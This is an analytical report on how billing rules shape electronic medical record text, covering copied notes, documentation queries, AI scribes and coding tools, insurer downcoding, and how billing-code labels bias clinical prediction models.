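Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote between 2015 and 2020. They counted text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all the text was duplicate. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection starts in January 2015 and text copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new. The method also misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

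Billing is only one reason clinicians copy text from old notes. Steinkamp and colleagues put more weight on software design, which requires a separate document for each visit and each author. Few clinicians have time to open old notes, so a doctor who wants colleagues to see an old but important fact has to copy it into the newest one. Nurses' care plans, which do not determine a visit's billing level, also consisted mostly of duplicate text. A fuller note can help the doctor who takes over at night, and it can protect its author in a lawsuit, where an unrecorded examination is hard to prove.

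Notes have also become longer. At the Oregon hospital, the median outpatient note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. After adjusting for the year, the author's experience and whether the patient was new, Rule and colleagues found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits. A doctor might write more to justify the higher billing level, but a complicated patient also takes more words to describe. Trainees' notes were 26% longer than other doctors' notes after a similar adjustment that included the billing level.

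Comparisons between countries give more direct evidence about the effect of American rules. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports on an editorial by three physicians, Downing, Bates and Longhurst, who used data from Epic, a large vendor of record software. American notes were on average four times as long as those from other countries where doctors used Epic's software. JournalFeed's *The Real Cause of Burnout in the EHR Era?* lists the countries as Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The physicians attributed the difference to text that American doctors write for compliance and reimbursement.

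All these doctors used the same vendor's product, so the choice of software cannot easily explain a fourfold difference. But the figure is a plain average, and the countries also differ in their patients, their malpractice law and how hospitals set up the software. *Protecting healing relationships in the age of electronic health records* reports that British participants at an international conference said hospitals using imported American systems had begun to face similar over-documentation. That evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the software contributes to the problem. Copying also happens outside the United States. In *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, a survey of 162 clinical coders in Portugal, 67% reported problems with copied text.

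### Notes after the 2021 reform

The 2021 change to the payment rules for office visits created a natural experiment. If doctors had been writing long histories and examinations because the price depended on them, notes should have become shorter once those items no longer affected the price.

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) reports results from American practices that used Epic's software. The data ran from September 2020 to April 2021, according to Physician's Weekly. Billing changed immediately, with the share of visits at level 5, the highest, rising by 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 24%, and the share at level 3 falling by 2.4 points. Notes did not get shorter, and the amounts of typed, templated and copied text did not change.

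In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) examined 1.7 billion outpatient notes in Epic's data. Average length rose by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, although about 40% of clinicians wrote shorter notes than before. The time spent on each note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes, so clinicians were producing about a fifth more text per minute. Organisations whose notes became shorter had cut back on copying and on tools that pull in text from elsewhere in the chart. Notes from May 2020 may have been unusually short because many visits early in the pandemic took place by phone or video.

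Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, studied 18,392 doctors who used a rival system, Cerner. A year after the reform, documentation time had fallen by 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty, but it had already been falling slightly before the rules changed.

Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. After the reform, 84% said they put less effort into the review of systems, and 41% said the same of the history and examination. About a quarter put more effort into the assessment and plan, the part of the note that explains the doctor's decisions. On a scale from 1 (writing mainly for billing) to 10 (writing mainly for patient care), the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3 among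 the 56 doctors who answered both before and after the reform. However, the doctors' impressions did not match the software's measurements of their time. The university had also trained them in the new rules, so doctors elsewhere may have changed less.

The old rules may still have affected notes despite these results. Doctors may have kept their templates after the rules changed, and Apathy suggested to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that they might need more time to change years-old writing habits. Some may also have replaced examination findings with longer explanations of their decisions, which now support the visit level. Total note length cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. The rules also changed nationwide on the same day, which left no comparison group. If old habits are the explanation, a model trained only on notes from after 2021 will still learn from text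 that doctors first wrote to satisfy the old rules.

### Queries and the low-sodium example

Clinical documentation improvement (CDI) queries affect the wording of notes more directly. Suppose that the woman with pneumonia has a blood sodium of 128 on admission, when the normal range starts at about 135. Her doctor limits her fluids, orders a repeat test every 12 hours and writes this (invented) progress note:

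> Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Low sodium, will monitor.

Coders treat "low sodium" as a laboratory finding, not a diagnosis. A CDI specialist therefore sends a query that cites the two latest sodium results and the orders, and asks which condition, if any, the doctor is treating. The possible answers are hyponatremia (the medical term for low blood sodium), another explanation, or a finding of no clinical significance. The doctor chooses the first and updates the note:

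> Pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Hyponatremia, sodium 128 on admission. Fluid restriction, repeat sodium every 12 hours.

Her care has not changed, but hyponatremia is a CC. If her record mentions heart failure without further detail, adding "hyponatremia" moves her stay from DRG 195 to DRG 194 and raises the payment by $1,198 at the fiscal 2026 base rate. If the record already contains "chronic systolic heart failure", which is also a CC, the payment stays the same.

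The diagnosis is correct in this case. Official coding guidelines let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, treatment, testing, a longer stay, or extra nursing care or monitoring, and her doctor treated the low sodium and tested it repeatedly. A clinician writing for HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, admits that doctors may once have ignored mild hyponatremia in a new patient, "but that should be listed as a hospital problem!" Under the guidelines, that depends on what the staff did about it. If a routine blood test had found that her sodium was 134 and nobody had acted on it, the diagnosis would not have qualified.

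*Interrupted time series design*, a study of injury data, quotes the American coding rule, under which a clinician's statement that a condition exists "is sufficient" for a code, whatever criteria the clinician used. Patients with sodium levels of 128 and 134 therefore get the same code if a doctor writes "hyponatremia" for both.

*Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), published jointly by the professional associations ACDIS and AHIMA, prohibits steering the doctor. A query must cite evidence from the chart and leave the doctor free to give a different answer. It must not mention payment, and its title must not name the hoped-for diagnosis. A yes/no question may not introduce a new diagnosis, so "Does this patient have hyponatremia?" would break the rules. Specialists may not search old records for diagnoses to import unless something in the current stay prompts them.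 The same standards apply to queries generated by software, including AI tools.

The guidelines are voluntary, and they still allow specialists to influence what goes into the notes. A query may offer a single diagnosis if it also includes an option such as "other". More importantly, the rules restrict how specialists word a query much more tightly than which charts they query. ACDIS/AHIMA accept "lack of business need" as a reason not to send a query. A hospital can therefore follow every rule while asking mostly about conditions that affect payment or quality scores. Even if every answer is true, the notes will become more complete for those conditions than for others.

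Hospitals expect to earn money from this work. *Improving healthcare value*, a 2026 paper on hospital addiction services, cites a 2016 survey in which 90% of hospitals with CDI programmes reported that reimbursement had risen by $1.5 million. But queries can also remove diagnoses. In one of ACDIS/AHIMA's examples, a specialist questions a diagnosis of "acute respiratory failure" in a patient who is breathing 12 times a minute without visible effort. Livanta, a Medicare contractor, has also used practising doctors to judge the clinical validity of queries when hospitals requested a higher-paying DRG.

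### Old injuries and case counts

Changes in wording can change how many patients appear to have a condition. In *Trends in ICD-10-CM–Coded Administrative Datasets for Injury Surveillance and Research*, Costich, Quesinberry and colleagues (2022) interviewed four professional coders and auditors from two large health systems. The interviewees warned that CDI could lead to codes that overstate severity or describe past conditions, and they were also concerned about copied text. If a patient broke a hip two years ago and doctors keep pasting "hip fracture" into each new note, someone may code it as a current injury, and the injury statistics will then include a new fracture that never happened.

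Four interviews can show how errors might arise but not how often they do. Costich and colleagues note that CDI concentrates on hospital stays, for which injury statistics usually count only the principal diagnosis, so extra secondary diagnoses may have little effect on those totals. The researchers also compared two Kentucky hospitals and found the cause of the injury in 95.6% of records at the one where doctors coded their own emergency visits and 87.7% at the other, possibly because of the coding software. The interviewees had expected doctors to leave out more detail than professional coders.

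### Wording with the clearest link to payment

Some sentences in clinical notes have little purpose apart from payment. Doctors can now bill an office visit by time, so a note may end with a line such as "I spent 32 minutes on this patient's care today". Admission notes often state that the doctor expects the patient to need at least two midnights of hospital care, because Medicare generally uses that expectation to decide whether an inpatient stay was necessary. These statements may well be true, but they repeat the terms of a payment rule and would rarely help a colleague treat the patient.

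Payment can also favour one medical term over another. *Natural language processing augments comorbidity documentation in neurosurgical inpatient admissions* (Sastry, Setty and colleagues, 2024) describes a neurosurgery department that ran a campaign to improve documentation. Its main targets included "brain compression" and "brain edema" (swelling), two terms that can raise the payment for a stay. Surgeons who adopted "brain compression" were using a term that radiologists seldom chose for the same images. A neurosurgeon who reviewed about 1,000 scans found compression in more than a quarter of them, but radiologists had used the word in only 1.7% of their reports.

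The campaign also addressed a real problem, because discharge summaries often left these conditions out. Among 76 patients admitted after it began, the summaries mentioned brain compression in only 43% of the cases that the reviewer identified, and brain edema in 9%. One reviewer's reading of a scan is an imperfect standard, and not every visible change needs treatment. But with so many omissions, using a term more often because it raises payment can make the notes more accurate, as with the sepsis codes.

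Payment rules probably contributed to long lists of normal findings, but the link is unproven. Medicare asked for such lists in its guidelines, and the San Francisco doctors reported less work on them after the requirement ended, but neither their survey nor Berdahl's observations measured how the lists changed with the rules. The evidence linking payment rules to copied text and note length is weaker. Both increased while Medicare was counting items, but notes kept growing after it stopped, and nurses also copy heavily.

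## AI scribes and coding tools that now write the record

Until recently, people wrote the notes, sent the queries and chose the codes, with some help from templates and search software. Language models now do part of each job, and their output enters the same records that researchers use for training data. GAO cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Large organisations have moved faster, and *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a survey in which every large health system surveyed had adopted AI documentation tools.

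### How a scribe drafts a note

Suppose the woman with pneumonia sees her family doctor two weeks after leaving hospital. With her consent, an AI scribe records the conversation, and a language model turns the recording into a formatted note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper about the Cleveland Clinic, describes how the draft then appears in the record software, where the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. Some products also suggest billing codes.

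A patient comes in about a cough and mentions that her ankles swell in the evening, and the doctor tells her to keep taking her water tablets. Writing from memory at the end of the day, the doctor might have recorded only the cough. An AI scribe's draft also accurately lists heart failure and the drug the doctor decided to continue, and this fuller note may support visit code 99214 instead of 99213. Riverside Health, a hospital group that uses a scribe made by Abridge, gives a similar explanation for its own increase in coding in Healthcare Brew's *the benefits and hidden costs of ai scribes*. It says its clinicians often finished their notes long after the visit and left out things they could have billed for.

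Notes written with an AI scribe are sometimes shorter. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 100 clinicians, found that notes averaged 9,442 characters with a scribe and 11,087 without. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 690 characters. A shorter note can still support a higher billing code, because visit levels no longer depend on the number of documented items.

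The clinician's review is the main safeguard against errors in the draft. A doctor will probably notice a wrong drug more readily than a plausible extra diagnosis. GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy, and it warns that some tools may not keep the recording or transcript. Without either, nobody can later compare the signed note with the conversation.

### How a coding tool scans a chart

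Coding tools work on the finished record. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that scan notes, laboratory results and problem lists, then propose additional billable diagnoses or more severe versions of those already listed. In the earlier example of low sodium, a documentation specialist had to open the chart and notice a result of 128. Software can check every patient's sodium at little extra cost.

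Coders may not work from a laboratory value alone, so a suggestion based on the sodium result still has to go to the doctor as a query. A suggestion based on words already in the notes can go straight to the coder, who accepts or rejects it. According to GAO, tools that leave the decision to a coder are already widely used, while newer ones may assign codes autonomously. Full autonomy would remove the coder's check, and even some people in the industry oppose it. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes one of them, Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells automation software to healthcare administrators: "I think we're in danger of trusting it too much."

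### Visit levels after scribes arrived

Trilliant Health, a data company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, examined visit levels at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of scribes. Its analysis, *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, uses insurance claims from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at every system. For returning patients, the smallest increase was from 59.8% to 67.2% and the largest was from 40.9% to 52.7%. The increases were bigger for new patients, and at one system the share reached 80.0%.

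The analysis has no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and much of the period it covers came before scribes were common. The 2021 change in the rules for office visits, which immediately raised billed levels, also came in the middle of that period. In an earlier analysis of physician offices generally, Trilliant found that code 99214 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems therefore probably would have happened without scribes.

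Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely to explain the increase. It argues that doctors may have underbilled for years, because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution, and that the software only applies the rules more consistently. It adds that fraud would have required vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems to conspire. But this argument addresses only deliberate fraud. Hospitals that separately buy software designed around the same price list could all bill more without conspiring, and some of the added codes could be wrong. Trilliant also proposes that insurers check the codes against the scribes' records of the visits, which is possible only where a vendor has kept them.

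A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) provided better evidence because it compared doctors who used a scribe with colleagues who did not. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) measured output in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. It covered 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, and nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. According to UCSF, adopters produced 1.81 more RVUs a week than non-adopters (5.8% more), worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and had 0.80 more visits a week (2.8% more).

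Adopters' RVUs rose 5.8% and their visits rose 2.8%, so RVUs per visit rose about 2.9% (1.058 ÷ 1.028). Roughly half of the extra output came from seeing more patients. The other half could come from higher codes for the same care or from additional services during the visit, and Holmgren says this question remains open. Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims, so the notes evidently met insurers' standards, but this does not establish that the codes matched the patients' conditions.

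The UCSF doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The university also has a stake in the result, since it uses the scribes and receives the revenue. A private gift paid for part of the research.

Vendors advertise much larger gains. PHTI quotes a figure of $1,004 per clinician per month at one health system, from a report on customers of the scribe company Suki. Wennberg and colleagues quote another vendor's claim of $13,000 per clinician per year. Over a year, both are about four times the UCSF estimate. Private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, which could explain part of the difference, but vendors also choose which customers to publicise. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and what it calls the coding arms race, reports that vendors once emphasised relief from paperwork, but that in July 2025 the company Ambience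 promoted its system partly by saying that it "drives revenue-cycle performance".

Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, said that investors, insurers and hospitals at a private meeting all agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity (Trang, 2026). She also told Axios that good data were not yet available for 2025, when scribes spread widely.

### Blue Cross estimates for hospital stays

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, published two analyses of hospital coding, in March and September 2026. Its members pay hospital bills, so they gain if regulators or the public come to see hospital coding as inflated.

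The March analysis came from Wennberg and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data partner. They used April 2022 to March 2025 claims for privately insured patients, from insurers with about 62 million members. They counted a stay as complex if its DRG required a CC or an MCC, and they left out DRGs that do not vary with severity. In the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% of the total. At the other hospitals, they rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

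The analysts estimated the cost by comparing spending in 2024–2025 with what it would have been if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since 2022–2023. They concluded that coding intensity accounted for about 20%, or 1.8 percentage points, of a 9% rise in hospital spending per member between 2023 and 2024. The calculation removes the effect of price changes but, as the analysts describe it, does not adjust for changes in patients' health. If patients were sicker in 2024 than in 2022, the Blue Cross estimate of coding's effect includes the cost of their extra illness. Crespin and colleagues did adjust for age, recorded illnesses and length of stay in their study of earlier growth.

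BCBSA also estimated that "more aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices" might be tied to $663 million in spending nationwide on hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion on outpatient care.

The September analysis compared hospital stays in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023. Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that more complex coding added $942 million to member insurers' costs over the two years. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that, or about 70%. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the added cost is less than $5 per person per year.

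The main examples came from patients having major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% among these patients, and recorded diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but blood transfusions did not. BCBSA noted that such secondary diagnoses may come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find. It did not show that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

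Neither analysis establishes how much of the change was due to AI. In March, Wennberg and colleagues selected hospitals by how fast their coding had grown, without recording which used AI. They inferred AI's role from timing, surveys, and press releases by vendors and hospitals. One survey covered only 43 non-profit health systems, of which 60% were testing or using scribes and 45% autonomous coding. In September, the association also relied on timing, noting that the growth came as more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. Coding intensity had also been rising for years before these tools existed.

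BCBSA's officials have been more cautious than its headlines. Luke Chalker, who heads its data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity", according to Bot Mutiny. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, conceded there might be "an element of correct coding", although she thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely.

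### Anaemia after childbirth

In the March analysis, Wennberg and colleagues looked most closely at anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. The diagnosis is a CC, so it can raise the payment for a delivery. Severe cases often require a blood transfusion, and transfusions appear reliably in claims, so the researchers compared diagnosis rates with transfusion rates. They classed a hospital as fast-growing if the share of its maternity patients with the diagnosis had risen by at least 30%, for example from 4.0% to 5.2%. The average share in this group roughly tripled.

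| Maternity stays | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started out recording anaemia at about half the rate of the others, so roughly the first half of their increase could be catching up, if they had been failing to record real cases. The rest took them well past the other hospitals. Selection probably exaggerates this overshoot, because a group chosen for its growth will include hospitals whose rates happened to be unusually low at the start or high at the end. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to triple the rate across a whole group.

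The comparison with transfusions is weaker evidence than it first appears. At the other hospitals, where coding hardly changed, 7.9% of maternity patients had the anaemia code in 2022 and 1.1% had a transfusion. At most about one in seven patients with the code therefore received blood, even though nobody was accusing these hospitals of upcoding.

At the fast-growing hospitals, use of the anaemia code rose by 8.3 percentage points but transfusions rose by only 0.4 points, so the additional patients were on average much less ill than those the hospitals had coded before. They may have had mild anaemia that doctors used to leave out, or they may not have met the medical criteria for anaemia.

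The coding rules allow for mild cases. Cheryl Ericson, a nurse at the consultancy Brundage Group, points out in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that the guidelines on secondary diagnoses accept monitoring as well as treatment and do not require a transfusion. Doctors first treat heavy bleeding with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract. Shawn Stack of HFMA, whose members manage hospital finances, makes a similar point in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) and adds that doctors often manage this anaemia with iron, other medication or observation. But Ericson concedes that some consultants have "pushed the boundaries" and that some hospitals may report the diagnosis too often. She would not query a doctor about anaemia based only on a routine daily blood count.

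A Blue Cross insurer's chart audit gives stronger evidence of unsupported codes, although only at one hospital system, which was among the largest national outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the system's anaemia coding rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. The insurer's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the coded patients met established clinical criteria. If the audited charts were typical, confirmed cases made up less than 5% of all maternity stays there.

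The insurer had a financial interest in the result and chose an extreme case. The published account also omits the number of charts and the exact criteria. Still, chart reviewers can find errors that don't appear in claims, and a rate below 20% is far too low to be explained by a few borderline disagreements. The audit doesn't show whether AI suggested the diagnosis. People running a documentation campaign, as they did before AI, could have produced the same rise.

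The cost of the anaemia codes is uncertain too. Wennberg and colleagues attribute $22 million of extra spending to them over the whole analysis period, while BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for one year.

### Replies from hospitals and tool makers

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents the hospitals that receive these payments, calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It attributes the rise in recorded severity to older patients with more chronic disease, the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, and changes in coding guidelines. The AHA adds that hospitals audit their own coding and that people still have to validate what the software proposes.

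These factors are real, and the Blue Cross cost estimates do not adequately account for them. But the AHA supports its claim that patients are sicker partly with a 5% rise in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, and it rises when coders record more CCs and MCCs, even if patients are no sicker. An ageing population also cannot explain why anaemia codes for women giving birth tripled within three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

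The companies that make these tools earn money by selling them to hospitals. They say that the software corrects years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The sepsis and brain-compression studies show that under-documentation can be severe, so the first claim is plausible for at least some conditions.

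The vendors' marketing is more direct evidence than the insurers' analyses that the tools increase hospital billing. Wennberg and colleagues list several examples. SmarterDx, which sells software that reviews charts before billing, advertises $11.3 million a year in new revenue for McLaren Health Care and $5.3 million for the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Ambience reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health. These are selected success stories, and they do not show how many of the added codes were correct. But vendors that claim such gains cannot easily maintain that AI has no effect on coding.

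Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had missed. Others, he said, "don't influence the patient's care" but still raise the payment. Even when the coding is correct, adding such conditions changes what the label means in a model's training data. GAO, which has no stake in the payments, concludes that the tools' overall effect on spending is uncertain and that policymakers need more information about how well the tools perform.

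### Automated downcoding and denial

Insurers are using software to reduce payments through downcoding, which means paying for a lower visit level than the doctor billed. PHTI describes algorithms that look for unusually high visit levels and automatically reduce them when they seem inconsistent with the documentation. Other programs compare a doctor's levels with those of colleagues who treat similar patients. If the family doctor bills the woman's check-up as 99214, an insurer's software might lower it to 99213.

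Insurers and hospitals disagree about how much human judgement goes into these decisions. Chalker told CNBC that Blue Cross insurers use AI to review claims but that a qualified clinician always reviews "any clinical denial". The AHA says insurers often downcode without looking at the medical record, then reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. Both could be true, since an insurer may not count a reduced visit level as a clinical denial.

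Insurers have a clear financial interest. Gale (2025) reports in *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* that Elevance Health and Centene told investors that aggressive coding was hurting their results. The AHA also accuses insurers of inconsistency because some downcode hospital claims but describe their own members as sicker when their payments depend on it.

Downcoding can hurt clinics that never used AI. An insurer that cuts payment for all high-level visits also cuts it for doctors who type every note themselves. PHTI says that practices without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after protests from doctors or scrutiny by state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the use of AI in downcoding.

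Lower payment does not necessarily correct the record. The woman's chart may still show 99214 after the insurer has paid for 99213. A model trained on the clinic's data would then learn the higher code, while one trained on the insurer's payment data might learn the lower one. Clinics may also respond to downcoding by adding text that justifies the level they billed, which a scribe could make easy by listing every problem the doctor touched on. No one has yet measured how much downcoding changes the notes.

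Whaley calls the contest an "administrative arms race". Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has warned that AI will "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, before longer-term savings (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Participants in the PHTI workshop generally favoured lowering the prices of services whose coding has risen. They also suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when AI has generated or supported a code.

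### When model-written notes become training data

Once a doctor signs an AI scribe's draft, it becomes part of the record like any other note. If a developer later trains a model on those records, the new model learns partly from the scribe's output. The same can happen when a tool proposes a diagnosis code, the doctor and coder accept it, and the next model is trained on it as a correct answer. Unless the record shows where the wording or code came from, the developer cannot separate the model's contribution from the clinician's.

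A toy calculation shows how such a loop could build up. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain diagnosis code, and that each time the developer retrains the tool on recent records, the share rises by a further 5% of its current value. This is the net rise, after doctors and coders have rejected some suggestions. If g is the net relative rise per round and n the number of rounds, then

coding rate after n rounds = starting rate × (1 + g)ⁿ

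If g is 5%, the rate rises from 10% to 10.5% after one round and to about 12.8% after five (10% × 1.05⁵), although the patients are no sicker. These numbers are invented. The growth may not be constant, and it could stop once the tool has found every chart with any evidence for the diagnosis.

Retraining alone does not make the rate rise. A tool that reproduces the average rate in its training data has a g of zero and preserves an earlier distortion without enlarging it. The rate rises if people correct the tool's errors unevenly. Suppose the tool wrongly adds a diagnosis as often as it wrongly leaves one out. If hospital staff search carefully for missing diagnoses but seldom challenge added ones, more false additions than false omissions survive, and the next training set contains more cases than the last. Documentation programmes that concentrate on conditions affecting payment would have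 this effect.

The loop can also lower the rate. If hospitals stopped recording a diagnosis because insurers kept refusing to pay for it, g would be negative. At −5% per round, the rate would fall from 10% to about 7.7% after five rounds.

The Blue Cross, Trilliant and UCSF analyses followed claims or doctors' output over time, but none measured this loop by following a tool through successive rounds of training on records it had helped write. GAO's review does not discuss retraining. To measure the loop, researchers would need to know which notes and codes came from the tool, which of them clinicians changed, and when the developer retrained it. They would also need a measure of the patients' illness that did not depend on the codes.

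## Prediction models that use billed codes as labels or inputs

Prediction models estimate which patients have a disease, or will soon develop one, so that staff can test or treat them earlier. Training such a model takes thousands of examples with known answers. Few hospitals can pay doctors to review that many charts, so developers often take the answers from diagnosis codes. The code then stands in for the disease, so anything that leads hospitals to record the code too often or too rarely affects what the model predicts.

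### How coding errors enter a prediction

Let Y = 1 if a patient truly has the disease and C = 1 if the record contains its code. Let x stand for the patient's features, such as age and test results, and z for the payment setting, such as the rules that apply to the hospital or the patient's insurer. Two rates describe the coding. The sensitivity (sens) is the share of patients with the disease who get the code. The false-positive rate (fpr) is the share of patients without the disease who get it anyway. Every coded patient belongs to one of these two groups, so the chance of a code is a sum:

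P(C=1 | x, z) = sens(x, z) · P(Y=1 | x) + fpr(x, z) · (1 − P(Y=1 | x))

The formula assumes that, among patients with the same features, the payment setting affects who gets the code but not who has the disease. A model trained on codes learns the left side of the equation, the chance of being coded, while a doctor wants to know P(Y=1 | x), the patient's chance of being ill. More training data makes the model's estimate of the chance of being coded more precise but does not bring it closer to the chance of illness.

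Suppose that coders everywhere record 60% of true cases and wrongly code 1% of other patients, whatever the payment. The formula then reduces to

P(C=1 | x) = 0.01 + 0.59 · P(Y=1 | x)

A patient with a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 30.5%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 6.9%. Both predictions are too low, but the patients stay in the right order because the prediction rises with the true risk. Random errors like these mostly weaken the patterns in the data, so the model needs more examples to find them, but they do not favour one group of patients over another.

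If a billed code's sensitivity or false-positive rate is higher where the code pays more, the model learns to make higher predictions for patients there. A larger dataset does not average out these payment-related errors, because they all go in the same direction.

### Two hospitals with equally sick patients

In an invented example, 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have a certain disease. Hospital A assigns the billing code for the disease to 60% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Hospital B, which gains more from the code, assigns it to 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it.

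| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| With the disease and coded | 60 | 90 |
| Without the disease but coded | 9 | 45 |
| All coded patients | 69 (6.9%) | 135 (13.5%) |
| Share of coded patients who have the disease | 87% | 67% |

A model that can tell the hospitals apart will rate B's patients as about twice as sick. Even without the hospital's name, the wording of a template or the number of codes per patient may be enough to identify the hospital. Part of the difference comes from B's fuller documentation, since B misses only 10 true cases where A misses 40, and part comes from unsupported codes. Both raise the model's predictions for B.

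The model can now also rank patients in the wrong order. A patient at A with a true risk of 30% gets a prediction of 18.7%, while a patient at B with a true risk of 20% gets 22%. If a care programme used these predictions to fill its last place, it would choose the patient at B, who is less likely to be ill.

Ordinary checks could easily miss this. If the hospitals are the same size, 10.2% of all their patients have the code, close to the true rate of 10%, because A's omissions and B's additions nearly cancel out. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals doesn't reveal the problem if the test uses codes too. Developers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, a model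 given only each patient's hospital would have an AUROC of 0.59 against the codes and 0.50 against the disease. A model could therefore improve its test result by learning the hospitals' billing habits, without getting any better at identifying which patients have the disease.

Two patients on the same ward can also be covered under different payment systems. Medicare Advantage insurers record many conditions more often than traditional Medicare does, so a model trained on patients from both could learn to associate Medicare Advantage coverage with disease.

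### Codes and laboratory results at two children's hospitals

To measure the sensitivity and false positive rate of diagnosis codes in real records, researchers need evidence of disease that does not come from the codes. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) used laboratory results in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*. They chose seven conditions that a blood test can define, including acute kidney injury, anaemia and low sodium, and checked how often patients with abnormal results also had the matching code. The data covered 59,298 admissions at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford in California between 2018 and 2022, with Stanford adults as a comparison group.

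The table shows four of the conditions. The laboratory columns count admissions with at least a mildly abnormal result, based on the same thresholds for both hospitals.

| Condition | Abnormal result, Toronto | Abnormal result, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
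| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Children at Stanford had abnormal kidney test results nearly twice as often as children in Toronto, but received the kidney injury code more than 15 times as often. A model trained on both hospitals' codes would learn that kidney injury is very rare in Toronto.

Across the conditions, severity levels and patient groups, the codes had an average sensitivity of about 20% and an average specificity of about 98%, so about 2% of patients without the abnormal result had the code. The low sensitivity overstates how often a code was wrongly missing, because an abnormal result that nobody acted on, such as a slightly low sodium, does not call for a code. But codes were also missing for serious illness in Toronto, where 616 admissions had results in the severe range for kidney injury and only 176 admissions of any severity had the code. At least seven in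 ten of the severe cases therefore went uncoded.

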